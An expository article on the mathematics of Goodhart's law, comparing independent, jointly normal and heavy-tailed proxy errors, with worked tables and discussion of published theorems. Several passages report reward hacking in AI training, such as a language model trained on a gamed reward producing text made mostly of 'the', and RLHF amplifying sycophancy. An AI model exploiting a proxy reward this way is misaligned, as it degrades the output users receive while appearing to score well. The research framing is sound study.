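# Proxy errors that run against true value in models of Goodhart's law

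## Selecting on an imperfect proxy, and what independent error does

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The best-known version came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit that wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Mathematical work on the law is recent, and much of it depends on the properties of the errors in the measure.

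A diner who wants a good meal cannot taste it in advance, and so chooses among the restaurants with the most stars. A rating partly reflects the cooking, but it also reflects luck, such as a generous reviewer, and some fraud. In *Fake It till you make it*, a study of the economic incentives behind fake reviews on Yelp, Luca and Zervas (2016) found that a restaurant is more likely to cheat when its reputation is weak, meaning that it has few reviews or has recently had bad ones. A weak reputation is not the same thing as bad food, since a new restaurant has few reviews however well it cooks. But to the extent that the two go together, fraud raises the ratings of restaurants that a diner would rather avoid, whereas luck can raise any restaurant's rating. This difference matters a great deal to a diner who looks only at the very top of the list.

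### The model

Let V be the true value of an option, the thing the chooser really wants, and let U be the proxy, the number on which the choice depends. The error X is the gap between them, so that

U = V + X.

(Several papers write G, M and ξ for V, U and X.) The equation holds by definition, because X is defined as the proxy minus V. The substantive assumptions concern how V and X are related and how often each takes extreme values.

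The usual measure of how two quantities vary together is their covariance, the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other, and negative when high values of one tend to go with low values of the other. Independence is a much stronger condition than zero covariance. If the error X is independent of the true value V, then knowing an option's value gives no information about its error, including how widely that error might vary.

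How extreme the high values of a random variable X get depends on its upper tail, the probability P(X > x) as x grows. A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential, meaning that e^(sx) P(X > x) goes to infinity for every s > 0. Power laws and log-normal distributions have heavy tails. A power-law tail falls like x^(−a), where a is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. Normal, exponential and bounded distributions are light-tailed. Any proxy over a finite set of options is bounded and so, strictly, cannot be heavy-tailed, but the label is still useful when a heavy-tailed curve describes the errors well over their whole range.

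Selection here means setting a threshold t and keeping every option whose proxy U exceeds it. The selected fraction is the share of options that pass, P(U > t), so a higher threshold means a smaller fraction and stronger selection. The true gain is the average true value among the options that pass minus the average among all options. A negative true gain is a loss, meaning the chooser would have done better to pick at random.

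Measuring the effect of a link between value and error requires a version of the same population without the link. If a table has one row for each option, with V in one column and X in another, randomly permuting the X column produces that version. This removes the link but keeps every value and every error, so both tails are exactly as heavy as before. Any difference in true gain between the original and shuffled populations is therefore due to the dependence, not the heaviness of the tails. The variance of U equals Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 Cov(V, X), so shuffling generally changes the spread of the proxy, and the same threshold then selects different fractions of the two populations. Comparing them at an equal selected fraction keeps the strength of selection the same.

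### The passing-probability identity

Fix a threshold t. An option of value v passes if its error exceeds t − v. Write w(v) for the chance of that:

w(v) = P(X > t − v, given V = v).

The average true value among the options that pass is then a weighted average, in which each option counts in proportion to its chance of passing:

E[V | U > t] = E[V w(V)] / E[w(V)].

The denominator is just the selected fraction. Subtracting E[V] from both sides gives

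true gain = (E[V w(V)] − E[V] E[w(V)]) / E[w(V)] = Cov(V, w(V)) / E[w(V)].

This requires only that V has a finite mean and that some options pass, with no assumption about the shape of either distribution or about independence. The true gain has the same sign as the covariance between an option's value and its chance of passing, which can differ in sign from the covariance between value and error.

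An example with invented numbers illustrates the identity. Half the restaurants in a town are poor (V = 0) and half are good (V = 1), and a guide lists those that score above 3. A poor restaurant needs an error above 3 to be listed, and a good one needs an error above 2. Suppose cheating is common among the poor restaurants, so that 6% of them have errors above 2 and 4% have errors above 3. Among the good restaurants, 1% have errors above 2 and none has an error above 3.

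| | Errors as they are | Errors shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a poor restaurant passes | 4% | 2% |
| Chance that a good restaurant passes | 1% | 3.5% |
| Selected fraction | 2.5% | 2.75% |
| Average true value in the guide | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| True gain | −0.30 | +0.14 |

A diner who trusts the guide has a one in five chance of a good meal, compared with one in two for a diner who picks at random. If the same errors had been distributed at random, the guide would have been helpful.

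When the error is independent of the value, the true gain is never negative, at any threshold and with any tails. Independence removes the condition "given V = v", so w(v) is simply P(X > t − v). A higher v reduces the amount t − v that the error must exceed, so w(v) never falls as v rises. The covariance of V and w(V) therefore cannot be negative. For two independently drawn options with values V₁ and V₂, it equals half the average of (V₁ − V₂)(w(V₁) − w(V₂)), and these two factors never have opposite signs. The argument also covers best-of-N, which means drawing N options and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, if w(v) stands for the chance that an option of value v beats the other N − 1.

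A loss therefore requires the error to depend on V in a way that makes better options pass less often than worse ones somewhere in the range of V.

### Two benchmark theorems

The gain is not negative, but whether it is large enough to be worth having depends on how steeply w rises, which for independent error depends only on the tail of the error distribution. If one option has true value 1 and another has true value 0, they pass a threshold t with probabilities P(X > t − 1) and P(X > t). For a power-law error with tail index 2.5, the better option passes 1.3 times as often at a threshold of 10, but only 1.03 times as often at a threshold of 100. For an exponential error with rate 1, the ratio is about 2.7 at either threshold. For a standard normal error, it is already about 15,000 at a threshold of 10. As the threshold rises, the better option's relative advantage shrinks toward nothing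 under a power law, stays constant under an exponential, and grows rapidly under a normal distribution.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved theorems for the fading and the exploding case. They mainly study training language models on human feedback, where the proxy is the score from a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) and a penalty keeps the trained model close to the one it started from. They show that the penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed error. If true value is light-tailed, some models stay arbitrarily close to the starting model and reach an arbitrarily high average score, with no more true value than at the start. To check that this result is not specific to the penalty, they also analyze plain selection above a threshold in Theorems 5 and 6.

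Theorem 5 is the bad news. Let V and X be independent, and suppose that:

- V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed: for two independent copies of the error, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows;
- the tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor, so that t^p P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p > 1.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows. The true gain goes to zero.

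The ratio in the definition of subexponential is 2 because, when the sum of two such errors is huge, almost certainly one is huge and the other is ordinary, and either one can be the huge one. Power laws and log-normal distributions are subexponential, and so are distributions with tails like exp(−x^a), where a is between 0 and 1.

The proof divides w(v) by P(X > t). This gives a weight Q(v) that equals 1 at v = 0 and leaves the weighted average unchanged. The proof then has to show that replacing Q with 1 everywhere makes no difference to the average as t grows. Kwa and his co-authors split the range of V into four pieces using a slowly growing function h(t). Between −h(t) and h(t), where nearly all the probability lies, the tail of X is so flat that Q is close to 1. Values below −h(t) are too rare to matter, and their weights are below 1. For an option with V between h(t) and t − h(t) to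 pass the threshold, value and error must both be moderately large. This is rare when errors are subexponential, and its total probability is negligible compared with P(X > t) even after multiplication by t, the upper bound on V in this range. Above t − h(t), an option's value is nearly enough to pass the threshold without help from error. V is about as large as t there, so these options drop out of the average only if the tail of V is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. The condition p > 1 comes from this requirement.

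For two power laws, the last condition means that the tail index of V must exceed that of X by more than one. If the gap is positive but smaller than one, most of the selected options still score high because of error, but a few with enormous true value keep the average true value rising. If instead the tail index of X exceeds that of V by more than one, V and X can swap places in the theorem. In the limit, the selected options then have only average error, and the whole rise in the proxy comes from true value.

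Theorem 6 gives a more favorable result. Suppose again that V and X are independent, and that V has a finite mean and no upper bound. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0, then E[V | U > t] grows without limit. The theorem places no other condition on the tail of V.

This proof is short. Pick any level c, and compare the options with V below c to those with V above c + 1. An option in the lower group needs an error above t − c at the very least, while one in the upper group needs at most t − c − 1. Among the options that pass, the ratio of lower to upper is therefore at most

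[P(X > t − c) / P(X > t − c − 1)] × [P(V < c) / P(V > c + 1)].

The first factor goes to zero by assumption and the second is fixed, so the lower group's share of the selection goes to zero. The group also cannot keep the average down as it shrinks, because under independence its members that pass have, on average, at least as high a true value as the group as a whole. Since c was arbitrary, the average of the selection eventually exceeds any fixed value.

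The condition on X must be slightly stricter than light-tailedness, as the exponential distribution shows. For an exponential error, the ratio is constant, so it never goes to zero. If V is standard normal and X is exponential with rate 1, strong selection multiplies the density of V by a factor proportional to e^v, which turns it into a normal distribution with mean 1. The true gain therefore levels off at 1, even though V has no upper bound and the error is light-tailed.

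Both theorems concern the limit of infinitely strong selection. Kwa and colleagues also simulated finite selection. They drew independent values and errors, kept the best of N by proxy for N from 1 to 65,536, and repeated each run 100 times. Except with the Lévy distribution, whose variance is infinite, value had twice the standard deviation of error, so the proxy was good over ordinary options. With normal error, true value rose steadily with N. With log-normal or Student-t errors, it rose and then fell in all six combinations they tried. The decline began at an N of roughly a hundred to a thousand in five of these, and only near the top of the range in the sixth. With Lévy errors, true value never rose significantly above zero.

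### Plateau, decline and loss

As selection on a proxy gets stronger, the gain in true value can level off, fall back from a peak, or drop below zero. Selection leaves the chooser worse off than no selection only in the last case, but writers on Goodhart's law often use the same words for all three. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out examples of a plateau and a decline under independent error.

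In both examples V is uniform between 0 and 1, so a random option is worth 0.5 on average. In the plateau example, the error is exponential. Once the threshold is above 1, every option needs a positive error to pass. The exponential distribution is memoryless, which means that the expected amount by which an error exceeds a given level is the same for every level. Raising the threshold further therefore does not change the mix of options that pass. If the mean error is 0.1, the average true value reaches 0.90 when a tenth of the options pass and stays there for every smaller fraction.

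To illustrate the decline, suppose the error follows a power law with a tail index of 2.5 (a density that falls like x^(−3.5)) and a smallest possible value of 0.1. The proxy and the true value then have a correlation of 0.89 across all options, so most people would call the proxy a good measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formulas give the following results.

| Threshold | Selected fraction | Average true value | True gain |
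|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 1.06 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 1.1 | 6.5% | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.52 | 0.02 |

Up to the peak, the results look much like the exponential case. After the peak, the gain falls toward zero, and keeping only the top 0.14% does slightly worse than discarding the bottom third. But the last column never goes below zero, and the identity implies that it can't.

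The fall occurs because a power-law error that clears a bar of height x overshoots it, on average, by an amount proportional to x. At a threshold of 2, an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 2, and its average score if it passes is 3.33. An option worth 1 needs an error of only 1, and its average score if it passes is 2.67. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore have higher scores on average, and raising the threshold tends to remove the better ones first. Selection creates this negative correlation. In the whole population, value and error are independent, and the proxy rises with true value.

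How soon the decline starts depends heavily on the tail of V. When V also follows a power law, with a much lighter tail than the error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same reversal. In their worked example, however, it begins only when the selected fraction is down to about one in four million, so a chooser could select quite hard without seeing any decline. For a uniform V with log-normal error, their numerical computations suggest that true value rises, falls, and then rises again to a new high, but they have no proof and warn that the computations may be unreliable. If the second rise is real, it cannot last, because a log-normal error and a bounded V satisfy the conditions of Theorem 5.

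A related decline can occur even with light-tailed error if selection is repeated. Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2025), in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*, modelled a population in which each individual inherits a genetic fitness, shows it with independent noise added, and reproduces only if its noisy fitness is among the highest. With both Laplace and normal noise, allowing fewer individuals to reproduce speeds up adaptation to a point, then slows it down. When too few reproduce, the luckiest individuals crowd out the genetically fittest, and the population loses high-fitness genotypes that it would have needed later. The decline is in the speed of improvement over many generations. Within any one generation, the noise is still independent of the genes, so selecting on noisy fitness cannot be expected to lower average fitness.

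Papers use the terms "weak" and "strong" Goodhart's law inconsistently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful, and they define the strong form by a negative correlation between proxy and value among the top options. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adopts these terms and calls optimization in the strong regime "actively harmful", which is fair compared with stopping at the peak but wrong compared with not selecting at all. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) redefined the strong law to mean that true value goes to its minimum, so the power-law example above is strong under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition but weak under theirs.

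| True gain under ever stronger selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Kwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off above zero | weak | weak | no special name |
| Falls from a peak back to zero | strong | weak | catastrophic |
| Ends below zero | infinite, if it falls without limit | strong if V goes to its minimum, otherwise weak | impossible under independence |

Kwa and colleagues call the result of selecting on the proxy "catastrophic" when it is "no better than not optimizing at all", meaning that the true gain is zero. One reader objected that this is hardly a catastrophe, since it is where everyone started, and that a company might take the theorem as reassurance that the worst case does no harm. Kwa and colleagues replied that they had meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing an old skill while learning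 a new one. They added that for a very capable system, behaviour no better than a random draw could be bad enough.

In an experiment that goes further than the theorem, they trained a small language model on the sum of a reward model's score, which stood in for true value, and a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" unusually often. Later the text was mostly "the", and the proxy passed a billion. The guarantee against a loss no longer applies here because the error is not independent of quality, since filling a text with "the" makes it worse.

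The authors say explicitly that, with independent error, true value cannot end up below its starting point. They studied independent error because they found it more interesting that selection could fail even then, although they accept that the assumption probably does not hold in practice. They said that a result in which true value falls without limit would require an assumption about how error depends on value, and they could not think of a simple one that would produce it.

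## Negative correlation when value and error are normally distributed

True value can fall without limit even without heavy tails. If value and error are jointly normal and negatively correlated, and the error varies enough, stronger selection always makes the selected options worse. But in another normal population with the same correlation, selection can work nearly as well as it does under independence. The difference depends mostly on how much the error varies compared with the value.

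### The gain formula

Let a = Var(V), b = Var(X) and c = Cov(V, X), with V and X measured from their means so that both average zero. The absolute value of c is at most √(ab). Shuffling the errors makes c zero without changing a or b. We also assume that V and X are jointly normal, which means that every weighted sum of the two is normal. This is a stronger condition than each being normal.

The proxy U = V + X then has variance a + b + 2c, and its covariance with V is a + c. To find the expected true value at a given score, split V into a multiple of U and a remainder R:

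V = βU + R, with β = (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

This choice of β makes the covariance of R and U zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so R averages zero whatever the score is. Therefore

E[V | U] = U (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Now keep only a top fraction. The average score of the selected group, in standard deviations of the proxy, depends only on the size of the fraction. Animal and plant breeders call this number the selection intensity, i. It is 1.755 for the top 10%, 2.665 for the top 1% and 3.960 for the top 0.01%, according to the table in Groen Kennisnet's *From selected proportion to selection intensity*. The selected group's average score is i√(a + b + 2c), and multiplying by β gives

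true gain = i (a + c) / √(a + b + 2c).

Breeders call this the breeder's equation. The tutorial *selection intensity* gives the response to selection as i times the accuracy of the measure (the correlation between U and V) times the standard deviation of what the breeder wants to improve. The formula also covers best-of-N if i is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use this form in *From Curiosity to Caution* and note that the expected maximum is close to √(2 ln N) for large N.

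Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance. The expected gain in true value from selecting high proxy scores has the sign of a + c, so selection causes a loss when c is below −a. Each extra unit of true value changes the expected error by c/a. In that case, the error falls by more than the value rises, so better options get lower scores on average. This can happen only if b exceeds a, because c cannot go below −√(ab).

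The table gives results for the top 1% in two populations. In one the error varies more than the value, and in the other it varies less.

| a | b | c | Correlation of V and X | Average score of the top 1% | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5.96 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | −0.5 | 4.62 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.75 | 3.77 | −0.94 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.96 | 4.77 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
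| 4 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2.67 | 5.33 |

The rows with c = 0 are the shuffled comparison. With the noisy proxy (b = 4), a correlation of −0.5 between value and error eliminates the gain. With the more precise proxy (b = 1), the same correlation reduces the gain by 3%, and a correlation of −1 gives a larger gain than independence.

Selecting on the proxy lowers expected V when the correlation between value and error is below −√(a/b), where a is the variance of the value and b is the variance of the error. If the error has a hundred times the variance of the value, the break-even correlation is −0.1. Even with independent error, though, a proxy that noisy would deliver only about a tenth of the gain from selecting on V directly.

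In the jointly normal case, a loss also appears under weak selection. Among options of true value v, the error is normal with mean vc/a and a spread that does not depend on v. The chance of passing, w(v), therefore rises with v over the whole range, falls over the whole range, or is flat. The gain has the same sign at every selected fraction, so it cannot rise to a peak and then turn into a loss. A loss grows with i and, like i, has no upper limit. In the row with a gain of −0.94, the loss is 0.28 when the top half is kept, 0.62 for the top 10%, and 1.40 for the top 0.01%.

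A chooser who can observe true value for a modest random sample can therefore find out in advance whether selection will help. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) contains a standard estimator for this purpose, the sample correlation between true and proxy reward over cases where both are known. Under joint normality, this correlation determines what share of the ideal gain the proxy will deliver, however hard the chooser selects. Without joint normality, it may be of very little use for predicting true reward among the cases with the highest proxy reward.

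In the second half of the table, the gain falls and then rises as c becomes more negative. This happens whenever a exceeds b, because the derivative of the gain with respect to c has the sign of b + c. The gain reaches its minimum, i√(a − b), at c = −b, and returns to its level under independence at c = −2ab/(a + b), which is −1.6 in the example. The minimum is √(1 − b²/a²) times the gain under independence, which is 97% if the error has a quarter of the variance of the value and 60% if the error has four fifths.

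This floor exists because an error that varies less than the value cannot remove the correlation between score and value, however error and value are related. Let ρ be the correlation between U and V. The best linear estimate of V from U has error variance a(1 − ρ²). The raw score U is also a linear estimate of V, with error variance b, so b cannot be smaller than a(1 − ρ²), and ρ² is therefore at least 1 − b/a. If b exceeds a, the floor disappears and the gain can fall to −i√a, where the proxy ranks the options in reverse order of value.

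### A fixed threshold or a fixed fraction

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that value and error are independent and work out two cases, one of which is the jointly normal case. They distinguish four possible outcomes of increasingly strong selection, based on what happens among the options that score above a threshold t as t rises.

| Outcome | Correlation of U and V above the threshold | Average V above the threshold |
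|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | goes to the maximum of V |
| Benign | goes to zero | goes to the maximum of V |
| Weak | no condition | stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | no condition | goes to the minimum of V |

For a normal V, the maximum and minimum are plus and minus infinity. The formal definitions overlap a little. If a correlation stays positive at every threshold but goes to zero, the first two rows both apply. Any case that meets the strong definition also meets the weak one.

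Their lemma for the normal case assumes that a exceeds b. As t grows, the average true value above the threshold behaves like

t (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

This is the formula for E[V | U] with t in place of U. The substitution works because the normal tail drops so fast that nearly all scores above a high threshold are only just above it. When a is greater than b, the coefficient is always positive, so true value grows without limit.

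A companion theorem deals with the correlation between U and V above the threshold, which behaves like

(a + c) √(a + b + 2c) / (t √(ab − c²)),

and so goes to zero whatever the value of c. Together the two results make the normal case benign. The vanishing correlation sounds alarming but has an innocent cause. The scores of the selected options crowd into an ever narrower band, while the remainder R keeps its full spread, so differences in score explain less and less of the differences in value. With a = 4, b = 1 and independent error, the correlation is 0.89 among all options, 0.53 in the top 1% and 0.42 in the top 0.01%. The true gain meanwhile rises from 4.77 to 7.08.

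El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already proved the version with independent error and found that the correlation falls extremely slowly. By their rule of thumb, a chooser is "essentially fine" while the selected fraction stays above exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by that of the value. This threshold is about 12% when proxy and value have a correlation of 0.9, and about one in fifty billion when the correlation is 0.99. The rule concerns how well the proxy ranks the selected candidates. A chooser who only wants a good group can ignore it, because in the normal case the gain keeps growing even when the fraction is below the threshold.

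Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) make the surprising claim that negative covariance between true value and error raises the expected true value. They reason that if high value tends to come with low error, an option that reaches a given score must have more value to make up for it. At a fixed threshold this is correct, provided that the variance of true value, a, exceeds the variance of the error, b. The derivative of the regression coefficient of value on score with respect to the covariance, c, has the sign of b − a. For a = 4 and b = 1, the coefficient rises from 0.8 to 1 to 2 as c goes from 0 to −1 to −2. For a = 1 and b = 4, it falls from 0.2 at c = 0 to −0.25 at c = −1.5.

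But negative covariance also narrows the proxy's spread, so the same threshold selects a smaller fraction. For a = 4 and b = 1, a threshold of 5 gives the following:

| c | Share of options above 5 | Average V above 5 | Average V in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 4.62 | 4.77 |
| −1 | 0.19% | 5.50 | 4.62 |
| −2 | 0.00003% | 10.37 | 5.33 |

At c = −1, whether the negative covariance helps depends on the comparison. The options above 5 are better than they would be under independence, but there are only about a seventh as many of them. If the same number of options is kept in both cases, the negative covariance makes them slightly worse. At c = −2, it makes them 12% better by the same comparison, and most of the apparent doubling comes from using a threshold that only one option in 3.5 million passes.

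Which comparison is right depends on the decision. A licensing board with a fixed pass mark admits fewer people when the spread of marks narrows. An employer with ten vacancies hires ten people regardless of the spread, and best-of-N always returns one answer.

Majka and El-Mhamdi go further in their abstract than in their lemma, stating that when value and error are both light-tailed, dependence "does not change the nature of Goodhart's effect". This is true when a exceeds b. But the derivation in their appendix requires only that |c| < √(ab), so the same formula applies to noisier proxies. For a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it gives an average true value of about −0.25t, which goes to minus infinity as the threshold t rises. Normally distributed value and error can therefore produce what Majka and El-Mhamdi define as the strong form of Goodhart's law, which they reserve for their other worked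 case, where the error is heavy-tailed.

### When negative correlation is harmless

Subtracting true value from the proxy only makes sense if both are in the same units, and often they have no common unit. Nobody knows how much food quality one star in a rating represents, and the scale of a reward model's score is largely a convention. Multiplying every score by a positive number λ leaves the ranking and every selected group unchanged. But the covariance between value and the new error is λ(a + c) − a, which is negative for any proxy if λ is small enough. For example, if the error is independent of value, halving the scores makes the new error negatively correlated with value. The sign of c therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. The sign of a + c, which determines whether selection increases or decreases value, is the same for every positive λ.

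In the extreme case, the proxy compresses the scale, U = 0.5V. Its error, −0.5V, has a correlation of −1 with true value, but the proxy ranks every option correctly. This is the last row of the first table (a = 4, b = 1, c = −2), where the gain of 5.33 is the most any proxy could achieve. Any strictly increasing function of V would achieve the same gain. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about a proxy that adds a constant to every score. Every score is then wrong, but best-of-N on that proxy works as well as on true value.

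A more useful example is a calibrated estimate, where options with a score of U are worth U on average. In the normal case, this means β = 1 and therefore c = −b. The error is then independent of the score and negatively correlated with the true value. Statisticians call this Berkson error, whereas classical error is independent of the true value. *Berkson Error* (2026) simulates a case where true scores have variance 1 and an observed measure adds independent noise of variance 1. A regression then predicts the true score from the measure. With enough data, the regression halves the measure, and the resulting error has variance 0.5 and covariance −0.5 with the true score.

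Halving the measure gives a calibrated estimate of true value without changing any ranks, so the top 1% have an average true value of 1.88 either way. The raw measure averages 3.77 for this group, twice their average true value, while the halved measure averages 1.88. Someone who selects by the calibrated estimate therefore gets, on average, the value it predicts, even at the very top of the list.

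The middle row for a = 4 and b = 1 has the same property, with an average score and a true gain of 4.62 each. Although its proxy is calibrated, this row has the smallest gain of the three, because calibration minimizes the variance of the error for a given ranking. Among proxies with b = 1, all of the calibrated proxy's error comes from ranking mistakes, whereas part of the others' error comes from a wrong scale, which does not reduce the true gain.

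When c is below −b, β is greater than 1 and true value rises faster than the score, so the chooser gets more true value than the score indicated. Stuart Armstrong discusses this kind of case in *The reverse Goodhart problem*. Armstrong notes that maximizing a proxy does not, by tautology, raise true value as much as maximizing true value would. People run this together with a claim that is not a tautology, that true value must eventually slow down and fall as the proxy rises. For any proxy U and goal V where this does happen, Armstrong defines a mirror-image goal V′ = 2U − V. When V starts to fall, V′ rises more than twice as fast as U.

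The mirror image reverses the sign of the error, since U − V′ = −X. For the row of the first table that shows a loss, the mirror-image goal has variance 11, and its covariance with its error is −6.5. The covariance is therefore negative for both goals, and the variance of the error is the same. The proxy is also unchanged and ranks everything the same way, but its top 1% lose 0.94 on the original goal and gain 8.48 on the mirror image.

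Commenters on the essay thought the construction was a cheat. If the goal is human flourishing and the proxy is GDP, the mirror-image goal is "twice GDP minus human flourishing". Nobody has that goal, and it correlates with GDP mainly because it includes GDP. Armstrong replied that this was his point. The two goals are symmetric in the algebra, so if people expect only bad surprises, they must know something specific about human values, and that knowledge needs explaining.

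Armstrong's more natural examples are cautious proxies. One is the logarithm of V, or another increasing function that flattens out. A commenter pointed out that someone who maximizes log V takes the same actions as someone who maximizes V, at least when outcomes are certain, so the negative correlation is again only a matter of scale. The other example is a person who cares about average welfare but maximizes the welfare of the worst-off. Unlike log V, this proxy can rank options wrongly even when outcomes are certain, and another commenter expected average welfare to drop when a policy went from mostly to entirely serving the worst-off. But average welfare is never below the welfare of the worst-off, so a policy that scores t is worth at least t. The error is therefore never positive, and a high score guarantees a high true value. Such one-sided errors cannot be normally distributed, but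 they show why a proxy that errs towards caution is safer than one might expect from its correlation with true value.

### A feature that the proxy rewards and true value suffers from

The harmful form of negative correlation arises when something raises the score and lowers the value at the same time. Let q be a quality that counts equally in both, let f be some other feature, independent of q, and let k and m be positive numbers:

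V = q − kf

U = q + mf.

The error is (m + k)f. Its variance is b = (m + k)² Var(f), and its covariance with true value is c = −k(m + k) Var(f). Adding a = Var(q) + k² Var(f) to the covariance, most of the terms cancel:

a + c = Var(q) − km Var(f).

Selection therefore does harm when km Var(f) exceeds Var(q). The gain at a fixed fraction is

i (Var(q) − km Var(f)) / √(Var(q) + m² Var(f)).

For example, let q be the quality of an essay's argument and f the amount of padding, each with variance 1. Suppose each unit of padding lowers the essay's value to the reader by half a unit (k = 0.5), but a grader impressed by length gives m marks for it. The results for the top 1% of essays by mark are as follows.

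| Marks per unit of padding (m) | True gain | True gain with errors shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 | 2.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.22 |
| 3 | −0.42 | 0.91 |

Selection does harm only if the grader overrates padding quite badly, because good arguments also earn marks. But even when the grader overrates padding much less than that, the negative correlation removes much of the gain that would remain if the errors were equally large but independent of value, nearly half of it at m = 1.

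These equations fit any jointly normal V and X with negative covariance if m is allowed to be zero or negative, but only a positive m can produce a loss. When c lies between −b and 0, m is positive and the proxy rewards the damaging feature. When c = −b, m is zero, so the grader ignores padding and the marks are calibrated. When c is below −b, m is negative, so the grader penalizes padding but less than it deserves, and the gap between good and bad essays is even wider than the gap in their marks.

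The variance of padding, Var(f), matters as much as the weights do, and unlike the weights it can change even if the proxy stays the same. With k = 0.5 and m = 1, selecting on marks helps when this variance is below 2 and hurts when it is above 2. If some writers discover that longer essays get higher marks and others don't, the variance rises, and a grader whose habits haven't changed can choose worse essays than random selection would.

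Many reward models are close to linear models of this kind, since they usually compute a large set of features from the text and take a weighted sum. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built a small example with eight options and six features. Three of the features have a weight of 1 in both the proxy and the true reward. The other three have a weight of +0.4 in the proxy and −0.1 in the true reward. Three good options and three bad ones involve only the features whose weights match. The last two options involve only the other features, in amounts large enough to give them the highest proxy scores. Ordinary training on the proxy settled on those two options, and true reward collapsed.

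The proxy fails in this example because the menu contains two options with enough of the disputed features to outscore the options made of shared features. Each of the two has a true reward of minus a quarter of its proxy score. To outscore an option made of shared features, an option made of disputed features needs more than two and a half times as much of them as the other has of the shared ones. The proxy looks safe if judged only by its weights, because k is 0.1 and m is 0.4, so km is only 0.04. If all six features were normal with equal variance, selection would deliver 89% of what it could achieve without the disputed features.

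The amount of f a chooser gets depends on f's covariance with the proxy. If the chooser selects a fixed fraction of the options, the average f among them rises by i m Var(f) / √(Var(q) + m² Var(f)). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) contains a similar result for training under weak optimization, where the rate of flattering answers changes roughly in proportion to their covariance with the reward.

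If the proxy rewards a feature that has no effect on true value, k is zero, the error is independent of the value, and there can be no loss. Yu and colleagues study this case in a theoretical model where the reward model matches true reward on some features and puts arbitrary weight on others that don't affect true reward. Their calculation assumes that the two groups of features are independent of each other. Best-of-N then falls short of the ideal by a constant factor, but it still improves with every increase in N.

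In their experiments, however, a small language model's best-of-N accuracy on school-level mathematics problems peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. A jointly normal model cannot produce a rise followed by a fall, whatever the values of a, b and c, because its gain moves in only one direction as N grows.

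## Heavy-tailed error that is highest where value is low

In a jointly normal population, negative dependence between error and value causes a loss only if errors vary more than values do, and the loss then appears at every strength of selection. Neither restriction applies when errors are heavy-tailed. A proxy can correlate well with true value and work well under mild selection, yet pick options far below average under strong selection. The outcome then depends on which options have the very largest errors, and those options can be too rare to affect the correlation much.

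### One extreme error

When two independent quantities have heavy tails, a huge sum usually comes from one huge term, as in the proof of Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 5. Probability theorists call this the principle of the single big jump. In *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables*, Foss and Richards (2008) examine how far this principle holds when the quantities depend on each other. If the tail of V is light enough compared with the tail of X, then P(V + X > t) / P(X > t) tends to 1 however strongly V and X depend on each other. Foss and Richards credit the power-law version to Klüppelberg.

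The tail of V is "light enough" if P(V > d(t)) becomes negligible compared with P(X > t) for some margin d(t). This margin must grow with t, but slowly enough that P(X > t − d(t)) / P(X > t) still tends to 1. For a power-law error, the margin can be t^δ for any δ between 0 and 1, so exponential and normal values meet the condition, and so does any power-law value with a larger tail index than the error's. For a lighter error tail such as exp(−√x), the margin has to grow more slowly than √t, so a normal V still meets the condition but an exponential V does not.

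Suppose that the error has tail index 2 and that nearly every option has a true value between −10 and 10. Errors above 990 are only 2% more common than errors above 1,000. The options that score above 1,000 are therefore almost the same options as those with an error above 1,000, and

E[V | U > t] ≈ E[V | X > t].

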